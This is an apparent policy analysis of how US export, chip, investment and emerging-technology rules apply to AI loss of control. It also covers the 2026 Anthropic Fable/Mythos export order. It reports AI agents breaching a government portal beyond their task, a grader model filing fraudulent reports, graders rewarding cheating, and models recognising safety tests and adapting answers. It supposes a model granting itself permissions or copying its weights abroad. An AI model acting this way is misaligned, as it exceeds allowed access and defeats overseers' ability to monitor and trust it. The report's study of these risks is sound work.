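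In one of the four cases, an internal model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. The automated program grading its work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, and marked some of the answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, has suggested that this kind of oversight failure contributed to OpenAI's earlier Hugging Face breach. A grader that overlooks successful cheating rewards it and makes it more likely. In a separate case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

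In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that held aggregate data on health spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026), but *OpenAI caught in Medicare 'hack', Australian PM reveals* (Hopewell, 2026) places it in June. The breach became public in late September, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. He said there was no sign at that stage of access to personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). OpenAI has separately disclosed unexpected contact between its agents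 and several American government websites (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

Public institutions have had accidents too. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September.

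These cases show that an AI system can cause harm without a hostile user, during training or testing, and in a country to which nobody has exported it. People could still stop the agents, so none of the cases was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The 19 published cases also cannot be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because OpenAI chose what to publish and the number of tasks its agents carry out without incident is unknown.

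AISI has also studied whether people can catch such behaviour. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests too, and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*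 (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently, and in AISI's evaluation the suspicion was correct. The finding is most worrying if models are less suspicious during ordinary work, because good behaviour in a test would then be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Inspectors of missiles and quantum computers do not have this problem; a missile, for example, flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

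### Viruses also escape

Like AI, biotechnology can cause a disaster without anyone intending harm. In 2004 the virus that causes SARS, a severe respiratory disease, escaped from a research institute in Beijing. Nine people fell ill and one died. That virus was natural, but an engineered one could escape in the same way. It would reproduce without help, cross borders in its hosts and put its own makers at risk first. In most rows of the table, biotechnology is closer to AI than to quantum computing.

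In the United States, organisations that possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, meet safety and security requirements, and report any release. These duties apply inside the laboratory, even if nothing is ever sold or exported. Someone drafting a framework for both AI and biology could therefore have modelled a rule for internal AI deployment on these duties. Including biology in a grouped framework does not justify omitting such a rule.

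A virus can evolve, but unlike a frontier AI model, it does not make plans or change its behaviour based on what it reads about a safety test. Biologists usually know which organism they are handling and what kind of harm to expect from it, although altering a virus can produce surprises. A general-purpose model can cause harm in many ways, and its developer may discover a new ability only after training. AI is also harder to contain in one respect, because a coding agent is useful when it has access to other systems, whereas a laboratory can study a virus while keeping it sealed in.

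Loss of control is distinctive mainly because the source of danger might work around the people supervising it, and less because there is no enemy. The Beijing accident is still a useful precedent for AI policy. It suggests grouping technologies by whether they can escape, which would separate AI and biology from missiles.

### Is AI a normal technology?

A more fundamental objection is that AI is not so different from other technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject treating AI as a separate species that will soon escape human control. They still consider it important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

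Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an invention's effects lag behind the invention itself. A laboratory may produce a better model in months, but companies then have to build products around it, and other organisations have to change how they work. Adoption is slower still in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation from AI to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

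Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A capable system becomes dangerous, they argue, only if people give it power over something important, and people can limit that power without first aligning the system's goals with their own. Engineers already restrict permissions, monitor systems, and build in fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and would not base drastic policy on it. They favour resilience, which is society's ability to limit and absorb harm, and would build it through measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger cyber defences. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

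Critics disputed the assumption that adoption would be slow. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people were already adopting AI faster than the theory allowed, often without waiting for their employers. In the group's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), the companies that build AI are the first to use AI that can do research. They don't need approval from customers or regulators, so AI progress can accelerate before the rest of the economy has changed much.

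The two sides narrowed their disagreement in a joint essay in late 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do roughly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI progress inside a company. They still disagreed about how soon any of this might happen. Kapoor's view seems to have changed little since. When METR published its results in November 2026, Kapoor told reporters that it was no surprise that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

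The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI and AISI responded to their incidents with ordinary engineering, such as blocking or restricting internet access and monitoring more of what agents do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of control, and there is no evidence so far that it cannot work. But neither organisation had enough of it in place beforehand, and monitoring becomes less dependable if models can tell when they are being tested. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also offers no protection against a model that its developer is already using.

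The argument over whether AI is a normal technology may matter less to a regulator than it seems. Resilience depends on people learning that something has gone wrong. Australian officials could not repair their portal, or check the other systems, until somebody told them about the breach. An incident-reporting rule would have helped only if it had covered an agent that OpenAI was running itself.

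## What do trade and investment rules for emerging technologies control in AI?

Export controls have more legal force than most frameworks that group AI with other technologies, because a company that ships a controlled item without a licence breaks the law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information need a licence. Section 1758, the 2018 provision on emerging and foundational technologies, required the government to keep looking for new candidates for control, and AI was on BIS's first list.

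### How Section 1758 works

The provision grew out of a dispute about investment. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's guide to the act, recounts that a bill in Congress would have expanded the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investment in American companies, to cover American companies' joint ventures abroad. Over many hearings, a consensus formed that this would catch many harmless investments but miss the same technology when a company sold it. Congress instead told export-control officials to search harder for technologies of concern, whatever the type of transaction.

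Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a standing group of agencies, including the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, looks for technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that older control lists do not cover. The agencies' sources include intelligence reports, CFIUS cases and an advisory committee that tries to look five or ten years ahead. They must weigh how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. They must also let the public comment.

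Once the agencies have identified a technology, the commerce secretary must set "appropriate controls" on exporting it, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country. Their strictness depends on the destination, the likely users and the likely uses. At a minimum, exporters need a licence for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. The secretary can also act quickly by telling a particular company that it needs a licence. In June 2026 the government invoked an emerging-technology power in a letter to Anthropic about a frontier model. The State Department must then propose the control to the groups of countries that coordinate export rules. If those groups have not adopted it after three years, officials decide whether the United States should keep the control on its own.

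The phrase "essential to the national security" describes technologies that a country would be very reluctant to lose, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to go wrong. None of the three factors officials must weigh concerns what a technology might do when its owner uses it.

Section 1758 also gave BIS less new power than it might seem. Akin Gump points out that the government could already control any item for national security or foreign policy reasons. The section required the government to make a special effort and set standards for doing so.

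### One narrow control on AI software

BIS began with a public notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which listed fourteen categories of technology, including biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics, hypersonics and AI. It divided AI into eleven subfields, including neural networks, computer vision, voice cloning and "AI chipsets", as well as ordinary ones such as scheduling, game playing and machine translation. BIS asked the public which specific technologies in these categories might be useful for weapons, intelligence gathering or terrorism, or might give the United States a military or intelligence advantage. It also wanted to avoid controls that would damage American leadership in science and industry.

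The same criteria thus applied to all fourteen categories, and every criterion concerned military or hostile use. The criteria follow from a national security statute, so a notice on AI alone would probably have used them too, although a shared category could also affect vocabulary in this way. The AI subfields are now more outdated than the criteria because they divide AI by technique and task, whereas one frontier model can now translate, plan, recognise images and write software.

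The first AI control to follow was tiny. In January 2020, BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) introduced a licence requirement for certain programs that train a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in images of the ground. It applied to exports to every country except Canada, but only if the program did all of four things:

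1. It had a graphical interface in which the user could mark examples of the object.
2. It evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples.
3. It trained the network on them.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

A similar program without a graphical interface fell outside the control.

BIS made the rule through a temporary category called 0Y521, which it had created in 2012 for unlisted items that may offer a significant military or intelligence advantage. A classification in this category lasts one year unless BIS extends it, and the government must seek agreement from other countries during that time. The government took this control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The members did not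 reach consensus, and the control expired in January 2023.

BIS counts 47 Section 1758 controls on its public page *Emerging Technology Division*. The United States imposed only one of them alone, the control on geospatial software. The other 46 came through international groups, including 31 through the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Those 31 include controls on 24 chemicals, four marine toxins and software for designing genetic sequences. The Wassenaar controls include those on spacecraft and software for designing advanced chips. None of the 47 covers a general-purpose AI model, although the same page lists AI among the fourteen critical and emerging technologies of 2026.

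Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the Commerce Department for failing to implement the 2018 law. The commission had expected the department to draw up lists of emerging and foundational technologies and then decide what to control. BIS had asked for comments on both terms but produced neither list.

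In 2022 BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and began calling every technology it identified a "Section 1758 technology". It explained in a proposed rule on the marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022), that the sorting had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". The toxins fitted both labels because they occur in nature but the methods for making and purifying them were new. A technology could also be well established at one company and still under development at its competitors.

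This is a documented drawback of broad categories, though it came from having two labels and would have arisen even if AI had been the only technology involved. The toxin rule is also evidence that a grouped framework can recognise accidents, because BIS justified the control partly by the harm that the toxins could do through "either accidental or deliberate release". Officials working under the same section could write something similar about an AI system that escapes its developer's control, but the remedy would still be an export licence, which does nothing to make a domestic laboratory safer.

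### From chips to model weights

BIS had an easier job with quantum computers, because officials could measure what worried them. The controls it issued in September 2024 depend on a machine's number of working qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and on how often a basic operation on two qubits fails. A machine with 34 qubits needs a licence only if the error rate is no more than one in 10,000. Machines with more qubits need a licence even at higher error rates, and a machine with 2,000 qubits needs one whatever its error rate. Both measures are related to the danger itself, since breaking encryption takes many reliable qubits.

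There is no comparable measure of what makes a frontier model dangerous, so BIS controlled the equipment needed to build one. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, recounts how these controls developed. In October 2022 BIS required licences for sending advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It feared that Chinese forces would use AI to plan operations, improve autonomous military systems and design weapons, and that the authorities would use it for mass surveillance. In 2023 it revised the technical limits, added more countries and began to require licences for exports to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operated.

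The main limit is on a chip's total processing performance, which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Chips are in the most tightly controlled class if they score 4,800 or more, or if they score at least 1,600 and have high enough performance per unit of area.

The Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, extended controls to the models themselves. It created a code on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that California's SB 53 uses. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 allies and refusal for all other countries. An exception would have let companies based in the allied countries receive weights if they took specified security measures. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American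 technology.

BIS treated weights so strictly because a terrorist group that obtained them could gain permanent use of everything the model can do, and because anyone with the file can copy it and send it around the world. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve nothing.

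The rule controlled where the weights of the most capable models were stored but placed no new restrictions on access through applications, so customers abroad could still have used those models over the internet.

Published weights were exempt as well. BIS's *Emerging Technologies*, a page of answers for exporters, explains that published technology generally needs no authorisation. The Diffusion Rule also gave policy reasons for the exemption. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models, including independent safety research, outweighed their risks for now.

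This exemption could have undone much of the control over time, because the rule also excluded any unpublished model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published one. Each new open model could therefore have released some closed models from control. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks, a given set of weights might have needed a licence for only about half a year. The exclusion makes sense if the rule is meant to prevent theft, because a thief could download an equally good model instead. It makes less sense if the rule is meant to prevent loss of control, because publishing one model does not make another easier to supervise.

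Even so, the Diffusion Rule came closer to addressing loss of control than anything under Section 1758. It quoted a 2024 presidential memorandum's statement that harm from AI "could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections. BIS also argued that spreading advanced AI in stages would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the weights and the largest groups of chips spread worldwide. But the rule did not describe a system that acts against its developer's wishes, so it falls short on the first of the four questions, whether an instrument names the hazard.

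BIS issued the Diffusion Rule under its general powers over exports and did not rely on Section 1758. The most ambitious American export control on AI models was therefore written for AI alone, by an agency that also regulates toxins and spacecraft. Anything the rule left out was not left out because the same text had to cover other technologies.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, it announced plans to replace the rule. The rule formally remained in place until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the new rule removed code 4E091 and most of the old framework but kept a few parts, including the worldwide reach of the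 rule on foreign-made advanced chips.

The new rule deals mainly with rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing it over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to China would have required a licence. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts to serve such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already did so had 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

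"A large amount" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million. That equals 2,500 chips that just meet the 4,800 threshold, or fewer faster chips. This limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. For late 2026, the Diffusion Rule would have allowed certain approved foreign companies about 4.3 billion per country, an amount that BIS considered roughly one generation behind the frontier. The new limit is less than a third of one per cent of that, so it applies to far more than the training of the largest models.

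Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

BIS says it wants to prevent harm from weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft", and disinformation. Each requires someone to use AI for a hostile purpose. In the rule's introduction, BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence" but does not repeat the Diffusion Rule's remark about harm without malicious intent, or the hope stated there that delay would allow time for safety work.

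Politics explains this narrower focus more easily than the grouping of AI with other emerging technologies does, since the rule concerns only AI and the chips behind it. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and says it is meant to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

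### Investment rules

Investment screening partly depends on the export lists. Any technology that BIS identifies under Section 1758 automatically becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS, which can then look more closely at foreign investors in the American companies that make it. The only AI entry has expired, so Section 1758 currently makes no AI model a critical technology, but CFIUS can still examine AI companies on other grounds.

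In 2018 Congress dropped the idea of screening American investment abroad, but President Biden ordered a programme to do this in August 2023, and the Treasury Department began running it in January 2025. It covers investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Depending on the technology, the rules either require American investors to notify the Treasury of a deal or prohibit it. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, extended the programme to other countries, including Russia and Iran, and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

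The Treasury's 2025 regulations prohibit investment in AI systems intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. They also set thresholds for training compute that apply whatever the system's purpose. The table compares these with the limits in the export rules.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Processing performance of one chip | 4,800, or 1,600 if dense enough | Licence for controlled destinations |
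| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Operations used to train an unpublished model | 10^26 | Licence to send the weights abroad |
| November 2026 rule | Processing performance that a data centre supplies to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau | 12 million | Licence for the chips |
| US outbound programme, notification | Operations used to train the foreign company's model | 10^23 | Investor must notify the Treasury |
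| US outbound programme, prohibition | Operations used to train the foreign company's model | 10^25, or 10^24 if trained mainly on biological sequences | American investors may not take part |

The outbound programme covers AI alongside semiconductors and quantum technology, yet its AI provisions are as precise as those of laws written for AI alone. Its lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data even shows an advantage of considering several technologies together, because a relatively small model trained on genetic sequences may be more worrying than a larger one trained on ordinary text. However, the Treasury uses training compute to decide where Americans may invest, whereas under SB 53 it determines which developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk.

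The European Union's list is less specific. In October 2023 the European Commission recommended that member states assess the risks to economic security in ten critical technology areas, giving priority to advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Its examples under AI included cloud computing, computer vision and language processing. The Commission chose the areas based on how far a technology could transform the economy, whether it could serve both civil and military purposes, and whether it could be used to violate human rights. The assessments were to cover the security of the technology and its leakage to other countries.

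The recommendation does not bind companies. In January 2025 the Commission issued another, asking member states to review their companies' outbound investments in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. Neither recommendation is meant to control how developers test or supervise models, which the EU regulates separately in its AI Act.

### The test case

In the test case, an American developer's unreleased model gives itself permissions on the company's own servers. Section 1758 does not apply because the case involves neither a controlled technology nor an export. The chips are already in the United States and serve an American company, so the chip controls and the November 2026 rule require nothing. The investment rules do not apply because nobody has invested in a foreign company. The Diffusion Rule would not apply even if it were in force, because the weights have not moved.

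American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If the weights were on the control list, the company might need a licence before letting an engineer who is a Chinese citizen access them to investigate the incident.

The Diffusion Rule would have waived this requirement for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries. An engineer at the American subsidiary of a Chinese company would not have been exempt. Now that 4E091 is gone, any such requirement would have to come from another entry on the list, an embargo or a letter to the company.

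In each of these situations, the law applies because of the engineer's nationality, and it would still apply if the model had behaved perfectly. It could hinder safety work if it kept a capable investigator away from the system.

In a more serious version of the test case, the model copies its own weights to a rented server abroad. Under the Diffusion Rule, this could have counted as an unlicensed export, and lawyers would have had to argue about who the exporter was. The threat of penalties might have given developers another reason to guard against such an escape. But the licensing duty would have arisen only when the weights left the country, by which time the company might no longer have been able to get them back.

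Export and investment rules therefore do badly on three of the four questions. They do not name the hazard, they bind the developer only as an exporter or investor, and they apply too late or not at all. The Diffusion Rule would have helped with the fourth, public capacity. It gave the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department the job of judging which published model was the most powerful, which would have required government staff who could compare frontier models. But those staff would have measured what the models could do, not whether their developers could control them.

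### Were these rules ever meant for safety?

Defenders of these rules can fairly argue that they were never meant to prevent accidents at American companies. Akin Gump notes that export statutes since 1949 have allowed controls only for reasons of national security, foreign policy or short supply. BIS wrote both the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule for AI alone, and neither would apply to the test case, so the gap comes from using trade and investment rules rather than from grouping AI with other technologies.

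Limits on chips may also make AI safer without being designed to. BIS estimated in 2025 that training an advanced model took thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. If fewer companies can get the chips, fewer can build a model that might escape their control. This matters even to a government concerned only with its own population, because an AI system that escaped in one country could do damage in another. Officials also learn from licensing where large groups of chips are and who uses them, which they would need to know if they ever wanted to supervise training abroad.

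But the controls slow only some developers. They are designed to keep American companies, which train many of the most capable models, ahead of their competitors. The 2018 act treats technological leadership as part of national security, and BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule so that American developers could still build large data centres abroad. If the danger first arises in the most capable models, the controls do little to reduce it.

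The delay elsewhere also seems modest. Chinese companies made both of the open models in the AI Security Institute's comparison, despite chip controls that began in 2022. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe by how much. But once a Chinese developer publishes its weights, the United States cannot recall them by requiring a licence.

A delay of a few months could still be valuable if somebody used it to make the next models safer. BIS presented the time for "safety mitigations" as a benefit of the Diffusion Rule, but the rule did not require any developer to work on them. Its security conditions were meant to prevent theft and diversion.

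## What happened when the United States used an emerging-technology power on a frontier model?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used Section 1758 to restrict who could use two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted the use of models over the internet. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, and the department withdrew its order eighteen days later. The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

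### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on cooperation between the government and AI developers. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the order was nearly identical to a draft the White House had abruptly postponed in late May.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The testing process would include a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a company could ask whether a model in development was above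 the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The order deals only with AI, but its scope is narrow. The tests cover hacking skills, and most of the other provisions are about defending computer systems and prosecuting people who break into them. It does not mention models that act against their developers' wishes.

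### Eighteen days in June

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable had safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking, and Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

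At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Its older models stayed available.

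Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable. The department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) points out that the letter did not explain this last phrase.

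Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic brought Fable back with new classifiers, programs that detect and block certain requests. These blocked so much that an older model temporarily had to handle some routine coding. The company also promised to give the government access to models before release and information about ways around their safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

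### How serious was the danger?

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. According to Semafor, officials were separately concerned about Mythos because Anthropic had given it to a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, that they thought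 was too close to China.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and says that, in the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, since no developer can make a model perfectly resistant. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

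The company supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the letter arrived, with outside assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the jailbreak, because the government has not published its assessment. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and network defenders had lost a useful tool. Anthropic may have added the extra classifiers to fix a real weakness, or only because it accepted a stricter standard to get its product back on the market.

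Before the dispute, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. These facts make retaliation a reasonable suspicion but don't prove it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

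### The legal basis

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is the clause in Section 1758 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that clause. The other is the export regulations' rule on foreign military intelligence, which allows BIS to inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries.

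Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are confidential and take effect at once. This one was unprecedented in its breadth. The military-intelligence rule applies only to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreign person.

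The wider reach therefore probably depended on the emerging-technology clause. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the usual Section 1758 steps of interagency study and public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked about the evidence, the tests behind the decision, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one.

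BIS had a slower alternative. Mayer Brown suggests that it could have published technical limits in the temporary 0Y521 category, which it had used for the geospatial software in 2020. Every developer would then have known which abilities concerned the government.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if an AI model is a controlled technology, the department could require a licence only for exporting or transferring it. Most people who use a frontier model never receive a copy, because they send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

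Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. Sending them abroad is plausibly an export, and giving them to a foreign employee in California is plausibly a deemed export. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would therefore miss ordinary users and mainly restrict the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

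Access to a running model is harder to fit into the law. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

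The government's best reply would be that a rival laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough answers add up to a partial copy, access begins to look like a transfer. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting abilities from its models in this way.

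The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. With enough effort, an engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one. This argument is persuasive for foreign nationals inside the United States. It is less decisive for a laboratory in Beijing, where the question is whether anything controlled has left the country. It also does not make distillation less of a national security problem.

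Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include software for cyberattacks. If a model gave a foreign user detailed help in building such software, the user would clearly have received information. But the theory applies only to dangerous answers, and the letter restricted all answers, including translations and recipes. To justify that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

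Most lawyers who examined the order doubted its legal basis but did not call it baseless. Rozenshtein considered its legal framework "facially plausible", and the Harvard essay described its backing as "novel and uncertain".

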